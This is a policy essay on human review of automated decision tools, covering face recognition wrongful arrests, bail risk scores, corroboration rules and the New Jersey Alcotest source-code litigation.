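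Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people to compare 78 pairs of faces, which stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw a simulated system's verdict and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. With its help, their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the score they would have got by always following it.

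The people with the final say were wrong 21.1% of the time, while the system alone would have been wrong 7.7% of the time. Even if they had accepted all of the system's errors, they must have rejected at least 14% of its correct verdicts to reach that total. In the example above, rejecting 1.2% of correct verdicts was enough to cancel the benefit of review.

Participants also gave up correct answers when the system was wrong, switching to its answer in 33% of cases where they had been guessing and 7% where they had felt certain. The experiment was harder than some real checks, because the faces disappeared before the system's verdict appeared and most participants probably had no training. An officer who can look at the person again may do better.

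The way a system presents its result also affects how people judge it. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave people either a system's verdict or its similarity score. Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict leaned toward "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. This is a reason to show officers the similarity score, as long as they know it is not a probability.

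### A judge and a risk score

Judges seem to defer less. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) introduced a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This score uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss court or be arrested again, and a local formula turns it into a recommendation for cash bail or release without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of them, chosen at random.

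| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge disagreed with it | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |
| It favored cash bail, but the judge did not require it | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| It favored release, but the judge set cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

The judge's decisions agreed slightly more with the score, but that does not show whether they improved. Nobody can observe what a defendant given cash bail would have done without it. Random assignment avoids this problem because both groups should contain the same share of people who would cause trouble if released. If more of the people released in one group go on to cause trouble, the judge must have missed more such people in that group.

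Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method and found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions from having the score. They also estimated that following the score automatically would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail, especially on non-white defendants. The judge's freedom to overrule the score therefore protected some people.

A second trial of the same score shows that judges can also overrule it to be harsher. In *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), judges in four Utah counties decided from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. They set cash bail when the score favored release in 53% of all cases where they did not see the recommendation and 46% where they did. They released 18% of defendants without cash bail when they did not see the score and 24% when they did. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial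 decisions, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

### Does a reviewer excuse a bad tool?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for such oversight. Green argues that most research shows people cannot oversee algorithms reliably, so the promise of a human check gives false security and lets agencies adopt tools they do not trust enough to use alone.

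Promising human review can also shift blame onto the reviewer for an error rate that somebody else accepted. After a false face match led to an arrest in Detroit, the software companies and the police chief, who were responsible for putting the technology into use, blamed the investigators.

Green finds the same problem in *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the state's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS scores at sentencing if they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. But there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score does change one, telling judges to use discretion does not make the score accurate.

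The best evidence that human reviewers can catch errors comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate a report of neglect. A software fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a wrong score than a right one, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. A fully automated system would have acted on every wrong score. Many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study is weaker evidence about large errors.

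The hotline workers had heard the call and could read the family's records. People in the face matching experiment had only a brief look at the same photographs that a more accurate system had processed. Reviewers probably do best when they have information the device lacks, and an organization should identify that information before relying on them.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) defend oversight but judge it by a stricter standard, which is whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that a reviewer with responsibility but no power creates only an illusion of control. They also want other people to monitor the system's overall results and enforce the rules, since someone who checks one case at a time can easily miss a pattern. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also calls oversight necessary but says its current form rests on doubtful assumptions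 about human judgment.

Green also opposes letting algorithms run alone. He would require an agency to justify its tool in writing, with evidence that the planned review works, and to get public approval before using it. These requirements are sensible for any device that affects someone's health or liberty. A hospital or police force should not count review as a safeguard until it has measured how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they add.

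### Building a better review

Reviewers should record their own answer before they see the device's. Green considers this promising because it has improved decisions in some experiments. It does not prevent deference, however. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study and the people matching faces all answered first, and some still gave up right answers. The order may not matter much for accuracy, since *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Answering first is more useful because it leaves a record of an independent judgment. A clinic can then send disagreements to a second reader and count how often reviewers gave up a right answer after seeing the device's.

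Reviewers also need enough time, and they tend to take less when they use AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the average reading time for an exam fell from 21 seconds to 13 with AI, which would save about 22 hours of work over 10,000 exams. Sensitivity fell by 7%, and false alarms also became less common, but the study does not show that haste caused the extra misses. In the face matching experiment, wrong verdicts lowered accuracy by 31% when people had 10 seconds and by about 45% when they had less, but the difference was not statistically significant. A manager should set the workload by how long a careful reading takes without AI, and allow less time per reading only if tests show that reviewers still catch as many errors.

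The reviewer must be able to see the original image or record. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI when its output is hard to verify. Many image models work on a shrunken copy of a photograph, so the device should keep the full-size version for the reviewer.

Authority to refuse the output is harder to design, because making it easy to overrule the device also makes it easier to do so wrongly. Suppose that, in the example, asking reviewers for a written reason lowers the share of the device's errors they catch from 60% to 50% but halves the number of times they wrongly overrule it. Total errors would still fall from 178 to 149. But a reviewer should never need permission to prevent urgent harm. A nurse should be free to refer a patient whom the device has cleared, and an officer should be free to ignore an alert. Clearing a patient whom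 the device has flagged could require a second opinion.

An organization can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting test cases whose correct answers it already knows. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who checks 50 cases a day will see a real error about once every 20 working days, which is too rare to measure the catch rate well from real errors alone. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The evidence for planting errors is mainly this arithmetic and experiments like those above, which also used planted errors. A clinic must keep planted results out of patients' records, and a police force should plant false matches only in exercises, because an officer on the street might stop a real person.

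Finally, someone has to check the decisions that reviewers overrule. A reviewer can disagree with the device more often simply by rejecting more correct decisions, although some guidance treats frequent disagreement as a sign that review is meaningful. In the example, reviewers overrule the device 218 times and are right in 120 cases, or 55%. A specialist could re-examine all 218 and find the 98 errors that reviewers introduced. This check would miss the 80 errors that reviewers accepted, so the clinic also needs the planted cases. Where it is safe, an organization can also hide the output in a random share of cases, as the Dane County trial did, and compare the results.

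### A lone reviewer with a small screen

Most of these experiments gave people a quiet task on an ordinary screen. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live ultrasound scan. A midwife who has to hold the probe, calm the patient and read a phone may defer to the AI more than the radiologists did, or she may notice problems that a still image does not show.

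A nurse who takes retinal photographs often cannot grade them, so asking her to approve the AI's grade adds little protection. She can still check that the photograph is sharp and belongs to the right patient, and ask whether the patient's sight has changed. A trained grader elsewhere can review the image later the same day, on a larger screen, before the clinic tells the patient to come back in a year.

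An officer on the street, however, sees the system's conclusion before forming any opinion, because the alert is itself that conclusion. Green cites research on live face recognition in London, in which police judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. A phone app that compares two photographs can hide its conclusion until the officer has judged whether they match, and can let the officer enlarge both.

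A reviewer working alone also cannot ask a colleague. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* cites research in which pairs of people matched faces better than individuals, although a pair did no better than its more accurate member. An officer who sends a doubtful match to a trained examiner should include both photographs but not the system's decision.

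## Requiring independent evidence before an arrest or other drastic step

Before an arrest, police need evidence that supports a face match without depending on it, such as a bank record, a phone's location or a fingerprint, because a face search tends to produce wrong matches that people find convincing. A reviewer's agreement is not independent evidence, since the reviewer is looking at the same output from the device.

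### Why a second look is not corroboration

A face search compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a collection of photographs and returns the faces that look most like it. If the culprit is not in the collection, the top match is an innocent person who resembles the culprit. An officer who compares the two photographs will probably see the resemblance too, and a witness probably will as well if police put the innocent person's photograph in a lineup with five people who look less like the culprit.

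A bank fraud case in Maryland shows how an investigator can treat a second look at photos as an identification. According to a letter from the ACLU (2026), an American civil liberties group, an alert based on face recognition software suggested Kimberlee Williams as the suspect. The bank's investigator wrote that comparing arrest photos with stills from the bank's cameras then "resulted in the identification of Williams". The ACLU of Georgia reports in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that she spent six months in jail for a crime she did not commit, and it accuses the police of hiding the face search from the court.

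Suppose that police run 1,000 searches. The top result is the culprit in 500 of them and an innocent lookalike in the other 500. A reviewer accepts 90% of the culprits and 50% of the lookalikes as matches. Phone or card records place 60% of the culprits at the scene, but only 1% of the lookalikes.

| Required before an arrest | Culprits arrested | Innocent people arrested | Share of arrests that are right |
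|---|---|---|---|
| Match alone | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Match and one reviewer | 450 | 250 | 64% |
| Match and two reviewers who err independently | 405 | 125 | 76% |
| Match and a location record | 300 | 5 | 98% |

In general,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of culprits with the evidence / share of innocent people with it).

The reviewer's approval multiplies the odds by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), while the location record multiplies them by 60 (0.6/0.01). The row for two reviewers is also too optimistic, because a lookalike who fools one person is likely to fool the next. If the same 250 lookalikes fool everybody, a second reviewer removes none of them.

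The formula also shows why some facts that sound like corroboration add little. A suspect living in the same city as the culprit is weak evidence, because thousands of innocent people live there too. If the software searched a collection of arrest photographs, an arrest record hardly supports the match, because everyone the software could have returned has one.

### The Fargo bank frauds

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent 163 days in jail after being accused of bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. A woman on the banks' surveillance video had used a fake ID, and police in neighboring West Fargo ran the ID photo through their face recognition software. The software returned a picture of Lipps from social media, according to her lawsuit, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition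 match* (2026).

Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted in March 2026 that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had searched the surveillance photos as well as the photo on the fake ID, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). This mistake matters more than the software's accuracy because a thief can put anyone's picture on a fake ID. Even a perfect match would have identified only the face on the card, which might not belong to the person at the counter.

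According to the lawsuit, Lipps did not look like the woman on the video, who had a different build, facial features and tattoos. West Fargo's police had the same lead and told MPR News that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. Fargo's police sent their case to the prosecutor on 2 June 2025, according to the police timeline in Coen's *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (2026). On 1 July the prosecutor issued charges and a judge signed a warrant, and on 14 July officers in Tennessee arrested Lipps.

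Lipps reached the North Dakota jail on 30 October and could not pay a $100,000 bond. On 12 December her lawyer told the prosecutor about evidence that might clear her, including bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The prosecutor dropped the charges on 23 December, and the jail released her the next day. By then, she says, she had lost her home and her car.

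The match explains only part of this time in jail. According to the lawsuit, Tennessee held Lipps while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. FindLaw attributes the long wait to her attempt to contest extradition.

The police dispute much of her account. Zibolski said his department did not know she was in the local jail until 5 December. He also denied that she was left stranded, saying a detective had offered her a hotel room and a ride home, according to Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026). Lipps is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. The city denies all her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

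Zibolski also pointed out that a prosecutor and a judge had both found probable cause, the level of suspicion the US Constitution requires for an arrest. But neither of them collected new evidence, so their findings did not corroborate the police file and would have repeated any mistaken assumption in it.

### Two investigations in the Jacksonville area

In December 2023 a police investigator in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, phoned Robert Dillon about an attempt to lure a child. Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles away, said he had never been to the town. Eight months later deputies arrested him at home in front of his wife, according to *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit*. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

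According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the match came from FACES, a search system that one Florida sheriff's office runs for police across the state. Dillon's lawyers say the police had evidence that pointed away from him. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a search of plate-reader records indicated that his vehicles were not in the county around the day of the incident, and the suspect was supposedly a "regular" at the McDonald's where it happened. The complaint alleges that the detective left these facts, the poor quality of the picture and Dillon's denial out of the warrant application.

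Plate readers miss some cars, so the lack of a sighting is weak evidence by itself. But investigators looking for corroboration have to count what they fail to find, and the judge should have been told there was no sighting. The suit also says the agencies had no rules for lineups based on software matches, according to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*.

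*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a second man, whom it calls "Nick". He lost his freedom and $45,000 after an investigation by Jacksonville sheriff's officers, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge later ordered the record of the case expunged, but a police report survived.

Dillon is one of 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States because of a false match, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* (June 2026). The true number may be higher, because a suspect may never learn that police used the software. Nobody has published the total number of searches, so the error rate cannot be calculated from this count.

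Most of these cases involved searches of large photograph collections on servers. They show failures of police procedure, not the effect of compression, and a larger or more precise model would not have corrected the assumption about the fake ID. Moving face searches onto officers' phones would let them make the same mistakes faster.

### What the Kentucky ruling decided

Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in 2024 after a face recognition match linked him to a fraudulent check in Florence, Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. He then sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, noting in his complaint that the Florence police department's own policy treats matches only as leads.

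On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to a Reuters report relayed in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and argues that he broke no clearly established law, which would usually entitle an official to qualified immunity, a protection from being sued. Meredith denied him this immunity at this stage.

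When a judge decides whether to dismiss a suit, he assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Meredith therefore has not found that Kilmer relied on the match alone. Kilmer can still contest that claim, and he can appeal the decision on immunity before any trial. Other judges do not have to follow a ruling by a district court, the lowest level of federal court, though they may find it persuasive. Because the ruling concerns an arrest with allegedly no corroboration, it does not settle how much corroboration is enough.

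In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking and held her for 10 hours. The victim had picked her photograph from a lineup after a face search returned it. In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's suit against the officer, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). She found that the officer had been unaware of the flawed face recognition, as SAN's *Judge dismisses claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest* reports. If courts accept this kind of lineup as corroboration, the Kentucky ruling will do little to protect others in Woodruff's position.

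Skipping corroboration can also harm a prosecution. In an Ohio murder case, a detective asked for a warrant to search the home of a man named Tolbert. He told the judge that police had "received an identification" from an intelligence center and did not mention face recognition, according to NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary of a brief supporting the defense. The face recognition search had returned photographs of several people. The trial judge barred the evidence found in the home, and prosecutors appealed, according to the ACLU of Ohio. If Tolbert is guilty, the failure to corroborate the match may have deprived prosecutors of some of their best evidence.

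### A misread plate and a bag of chips

Plate readers and gun detectors operate closer to the scene than face searches do, and police may act on their alerts within minutes. One night in March 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco patrol car misread a 3 as a 7 on the license plate of Denise Green's Lexus. The resulting number belonged to a stolen GMC truck. The picture was too blurred for the officers to read the plate, so they radioed the misread number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that it was on the stolen list.

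That confirmation was worthless because the dispatcher checked the device's incorrect reading of the plate. A sergeant then stopped Green without reading her plate himself. No one checked the real number until several officers had pointed guns at her, handcuffed her and made her kneel.

Green sued, and in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court let her case go to a jury and noted that an unconfirmed plate-reader hit does not by itself justify a stop. The sergeant could have caught the error in a few seconds by reading the plate or by checking the record, which listed a truck, against Green's Lexus.

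In the Baltimore County case, the failure came later in the process. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside Kenwood High School after football practice with an empty Doritos bag. Omnilert's software, which analyzes video from the school's cameras, mistook the bag for a gun.

Several people then handled the alert:

1. Omnilert's staff looked at the image and forwarded it to the school district's security team.
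2. The security team saw no gun and canceled the alert.
3. The principal, who did not realize that the team had canceled it, reported it to the police officer assigned to the school.
4. That officer called the local precinct for help.
5. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and searched him. They found no weapon.

The security team's review caught the false alarm, but the principal did not learn the result in time. A cancellation should go automatically to everyone who received the alert, and whoever calls the police should have to check the alert's current status first. The responding officers also needed to see the image, not just a report of a gun. Omnilert acknowledged the false alarm but said the process had worked as intended, which is true only if the process ends when the company forwards the image.

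There is no public evidence that compression caused either error, and the San Francisco reader is older than the compressed neural networks in today's cameras. But small devices could make such errors more common, and the same checks would catch them.

### Rules on acting on a match

Many American police departments have a leads-only policy, under which a facial recognition match can start an investigation but cannot justify an arrest. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a match alone is not probable cause. After the Lipps case, Fargo issued a temporary order, described in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), and then adopted a full policy.

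The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) bans arrests based solely on a match. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor must check that independent evidence supports the match. Officers must also submit all the images from an incident. This rule addresses the mistake about the fake ID more directly than the policy's ban on using other police departments' software. The policy's examples of further evidence include interviews, phone data, bank records and social media accounts. A dated social media post from another city is independent evidence, but more photographs of the same face merely repeat the match.

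Some state laws impose a probable cause requirement, while others limit face searches to serious or violent crimes, according to *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026). ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act bars anyone from acting on a match from a high-risk remote identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate. EU or national law can also waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where an error is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty, if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The EU has postponed the rule until 2 December 2027.

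| Rule | What it requires besides the match | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fargo's policy | Independent evidence and a supervisor's review | Only an internal rule |
| Detroit's 2024 legal settlement | More than a lineup that directly follows the search | Covers one city |
| Maryland's state law | Additional evidence, independently obtained | Does not say how strong it must be |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Separate confirmation by two people | Both may be fooled by the same resemblance |
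| Arrest law in England and Wales | Reasonable suspicion and a need to arrest | Not written for face recognition |

Two other articles of the AI Act come closer to requiring corroboration. Article 5, on live identification by police, and Article 26, on searches of recorded images, both forbid basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. Article 5 already applies, but the EU has postponed Article 26. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the British government consulted on a dedicated legal framework for police face recognition. British police guidance has an officer decide whether to act on a live alert, and the officer can ask questions before making an arrest.

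Many of these rules bar arrests based "solely" on a match, which is a weak point because an officer can comply by adding a fact that hardly supports the match. Detroit's settlement is the most useful model because it deals with the lineup problem directly. A good rule would require at least one fact that did not come from comparing faces and would be unlikely if the match were wrong. It would also require officers to tell the judge about the search and any evidence against the match.

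A rule requiring independent evidence before an arrest needs enforcement. In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested a man named Killinger after a face recognition match. The officer later testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. A computer system that blocks a case from going to the prosecutor until someone has entered the independent evidence would be harder to ignore than a written policy.

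### Confirmatory tests in medicine

Doctors have long separated screening from diagnosis. Suppose a handheld ultrasound device marks a breast lump as suspicious. A second radiologist would be looking at the same scan again, while a biopsy provides tissue for a pathologist to examine under a microscope. Surgeons normally want the biopsy result before they remove a breast.

The confirmatory test should not share the weaknesses of the original test. Since 2019 the World Health Organization has recommended three consecutive positive results, from different test products, before diagnosing HIV. Using the same product again could repeat the same error, for example if it reacts to a harmless antibody in the patient's blood. Running the same compressed model on another photograph of the same eye has a similar weakness, because whatever caused the first error is probably still there.

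In the earlier eye-screening example, sending all 135 flagged patients to a specialist leads to about 70 unnecessary appointments. Laser treatment for retinopathy destroys some retinal tissue, so treating all 135 without an examination would permanently damage eyes that did not need the laser.

Doctors sometimes start treatment before a diagnosis is confirmed. When they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, they take blood samples and start antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive, because the patient could die in the meantime and antibiotics are easy to stop. But they scan a stroke patient's brain before giving a drug that dissolves clots, even though brain tissue dies with each minute of delay, because the drug can kill the patient if the stroke is a bleed.

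### What waiting costs

Requiring corroboration also has a drawback in policing. In the illustration above, requiring a location record instead of one reviewer's approval spares 245 innocent people from arrest but leaves another 150 culprits free until police find other evidence. Some of these culprits may commit more crimes or flee.

In the documented cases, however, the police had plenty of time. Fargo police sent their file to the prosecutor six weeks before Lipps's arrest. Eight months passed between the phone call to Dillon and his arrest, and about a year and a half between the frauds and Williams's arrest. Checking bank or phone records probably wouldn't have delayed any of these arrests by much.

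A kidnapping or a report of a gunman is different, because someone could die while police wait for records. Police can still begin with steps that are easy to reverse, such as watching the person, looking at live video, or stopping the person briefly to ask questions. Even these steps can do harm, as Green and Allen found, so officers should use no more force than the evidence justifies.

If police have to arrest someone before they can corroborate the match, they should look for independent evidence within a day or two, including evidence that would clear the person. The deadline has to apply to whichever agency is holding the suspect, since Fargo's police say they did not know where Lipps was. Police could have checked her bank records in July, but a Fargo detective did not interview her until 19 December, 158 days after her arrest.

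## Letting defendants and courts examine a device's output

When prosecutors use a device's output in court, the defendant needs a way to show that it is wrong. A lawyer cannot cross-examine a camera or a breath tester as she would a witness, so an expert for the defense needs records of what data the device received and how it processed that data.

| What the court needs | What the defense can check with it |
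|---|---|
| The exact software version | Whether published tests used the same version |
| The original input, such as the full-size photograph | Whether the device received a poor image or the wrong one |
| Error rates at the threshold in use | How often the device makes this kind of mistake |
| Logs of readings, settings, faults and maintenance | Whether the device was working properly, and whether the result follows from the readings |
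| A device or a copy of its software | Whether it gives the same answer again, and how it handles other inputs |

A dispute over a breath tester in New Jersey shows why each item matters. The device is not AI, but a court can convict a driver on its output alone.

### The Alcotest case

In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing device made by Draeger. A driver blows into the device twice, and it measures the alcohol in each breath with both infrared light and a fuel cell, giving four readings. If the readings are close enough together, the device reports the lowest, cut to two decimal places, so 0.079% becomes 0.07%. If they are too far apart, the driver gives a third breath. A result of 0.08% is enough for a conviction.

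In *State v. Chun*, Draeger at first refused to release the source code, the instructions its programmers had written. Michael Patrick King, a retired judge whom the New Jersey Supreme Court had appointed to hear the evidence, therefore had to rely on black-box tests, which feed the device known concentrations of alcohol and check the readings. After four months of testimony, he found the device reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and the court sent it back to King so that the defense could examine the code. An order in the case limited this review to software versions 3.8 and 3.11.

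### What the code review found

The infrared sensor gives a new reading every quarter of a second while the driver blows. The software averages the first two, averages that result with the third, and so on. With four readings, this gives

result = *r*₁/8 + *r*₂/8 + *r*₃/4 + *r*₄/2.

If the readings are 0.060, 0.070, 0.080 and 0.090, the ordinary average is 0.075, which the device would report as 0.07. The software's method gives 0.081, which the device would report as 0.08.

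Schneier's *Software Problems with a Breath Alcohol Detector* quotes a summary of the findings of Base One, the software firm that worked for the defense. Base One called the averaging an error and said it gave the first reading the most weight, but the formula gives the last reading the most. The court accepted the method because the last air to leave the lungs comes from the deepest part and best reflects the alcohol in the blood. The device also waits for the infrared measurement to level off, so its final readings should differ less than those in the example. According to the security reviewer Dale Peterson, the experts disagreed about whether the programmers had intended this method, and a one-line comment in the code could have settled the question.

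Base One also criticized the software's numerical resolution. The device's sensors produce 12-bit readings, which are whole numbers from 0 to 4,095. According to Base One, the software divided the final averages by 256, which left 16 possible values, and then halved the infrared value, which left 8. Keeping only 16 values would resemble 4-bit quantization. If those values had to cover a range from 0 to 0.40%, they would be about 0.027 percentage points apart, too far apart to distinguish 0.07% from 0.08%.

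That is hard to reconcile with the black-box tests, in which the device measured known concentrations within the permitted range. Base One may have been describing an intermediate step. The court's discussion of the code does not mention the claim. The State and Draeger responded to the criticisms of the code in general terms, saying that most of them concerned programming style and not actual errors.

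The review also revealed a hidden correction. Fuel cells react more slowly as they age, so the device stops measuring too early and reads too low. To compensate, the software can raise the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. If both breaths give 0.087 by infrared and 0.079 by fuel cell, the correction can raise the lower figure to 0.081, which changes the reported result from 0.07 to 0.08.

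The court considered the correction fair because the uncorrected reading would have been too low. But the correction meant the two measurements were not fully independent, and witnesses had cited their independence as a reason to trust the device. The independent experts who examined the code had missed the correction, and the court learned of it only when Brian Shaffer, a Draeger programmer, mentioned it near the end of his testimony. Examining source code therefore does not replace questioning the people who wrote it.

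Draeger's own expert found a bug that affected drivers who gave three breaths. Three breaths produce six readings, but the software set aside memory for only four, and it corrupted the second fuel-cell reading. The following readings are invented to show the effect.

| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.081 |

The first two breath readings disagree, so the driver gives a third breath, whose reading agrees with the second. The lowest reading is 0.079, so the correct result is 0.07. The device misses that reading, uses 0.081 instead and reports 0.08, which is enough to convict.

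Defense lawyers published a longer list of complaints in *Summary of the Software House Findings for the Source Code*. It includes 19,400 potential errors, but the automatic checker that Base One used also flags harmless code. A more worrying complaint is that the software ignored some faults until they had occurred 32 times in a row, so a fault that kept disappearing after 31 occurrences would never trigger a warning. Draeger had also switched off a function that shuts the device down after a serious software failure. The court ordered the State to have it switched back on, but agreed with most of the experts that such a failure would probably freeze the device rather than produce a false result.

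### A setting that black-box tests could not catch

A setting the State had chosen troubled the court most. An earlier court decision had misstated how far apart the readings could be. The head of the state's forensic laboratory knew the statement was mathematically wrong, but the State had Draeger reprogram the device to match it. Version 3.11 accepted readings within 0.01 points or 10% of their average, whichever was larger, which doubled the proper range.

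One of the court's examples has readings of 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, with an average of 0.086. Version 3.11 would accept readings from 0.076 to 0.096, and so report 0.08. The court allowed a difference from the average of only 0.005 points or 5%, whichever is larger. The reading of 0.080 is outside the resulting range of 0.081 to 0.091, so the result is invalid.

Engineers who tested the device against its specification would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the specification. About one driver in 20 would have had to give a third breath under the proper range, but almost nobody did under the doubled range. The State argued that this had not affected anyone's rights. The court disagreed, because a third breath might have cleared some of the drivers who should have been asked for one.

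### Why the court still admitted most results

New Jersey law required that scientists generally accept the device, not proof that it never made mistakes. The black-box tests supported the device's basic accuracy, and the court concluded that, of the main problems found in the code, only the memory bug could produce a false report. It also noted that dropping the third decimal favors the driver, and that the standard conversion from breath to blood alcohol underestimates the level in most people. It acknowledged that the conversion might overestimate the level in a few people, whom the average does not protect.

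The court could correct past results because the device printed every reading, not just the final one. For each pending case with two breaths, it ordered the State to check the four readings against the proper range, and it did not allow results that failed the check as proof that a driver was over the limit. For cases with three breaths, the State had to recalculate the result with a corrected formula. If the device had kept only its final answer, the court would have had to exclude every three-breath result or accept some false ones. A court would face the same choice with a face recognition app that stores only "match".

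The court also set rules for the future:

- The device must print its software version on each report.
- Only the manufacturer may change the software, and the State must announce changes to the public and to the state bar association.
- Draeger must offer defense lawyers and their experts training like that given to the State.
- The prosecution must hand over twelve documents about the device and its maintenance, and the operator must be available to testify.
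- Technicians must calibrate each device every six months instead of every year.

The court also endorsed a central database of results. The state's *Evidential Breath Test Data File Header Descriptions* lists what each record contains, including the device's serial number, software version and number of calibrations. The device numbers its tests in sequence, so a missing number could alert the defense to a missing record. Users can download all of a device's results and calibration records, according to the New Jersey Office of Forensic Sciences' *Alcotest*.

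These measures gave the defense much less access than having its own device would have. *Untestable Drunk Driving Test*, a report from Seton Hall University's law school, describes the manufacturer's refusal to sell a device for independent tests and a contract that barred reverse engineering. *More on Access to Alcohol Breath Tester Source Code* (2009) reports that a Minnesota appeals court refused to release another breath tester's source code because the defendants had not shown that it "may relate to their guilt or innocence". That standard is almost impossible to meet, because defendants would have to describe an error in code they have never seen. In New Jersey, nobody outside Draeger could have described the memory bug before the review.

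Fixing the software took longer than the court's 2008 order suggests. By 2013 the State was asking to keep version 3.11, arguing that the replacement would make the database unusable, according to Midpage's *State v. Chun*. That year the court again found the device reliable and rejected a claim that the State had failed to carry out the order, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

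Bad maintenance can also make a device unreliable, even if its code is good. Eileen Cassidy pleaded guilty solely because of a result from an Alcotest device. Prosecutors later charged a police coordinator over his calibration of that device and others, which together had tested about 20,000 people, according to Justia's *New Jersey v. Cassidy*. A defendant in her position needs the maintenance log as much as the source code. In a later case, the New Jersey Supreme Court addressed a dispute over the availability of a 180-page spreadsheet that listed calibrations of every Alcotest in the state from 2008 to 2016.

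### A risk score with secret weights

Judges who use risk scores often know far less about them than the New Jersey court learned about the Alcotest. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, treated its method of weighing the answers used to calculate the scores as a trade secret.

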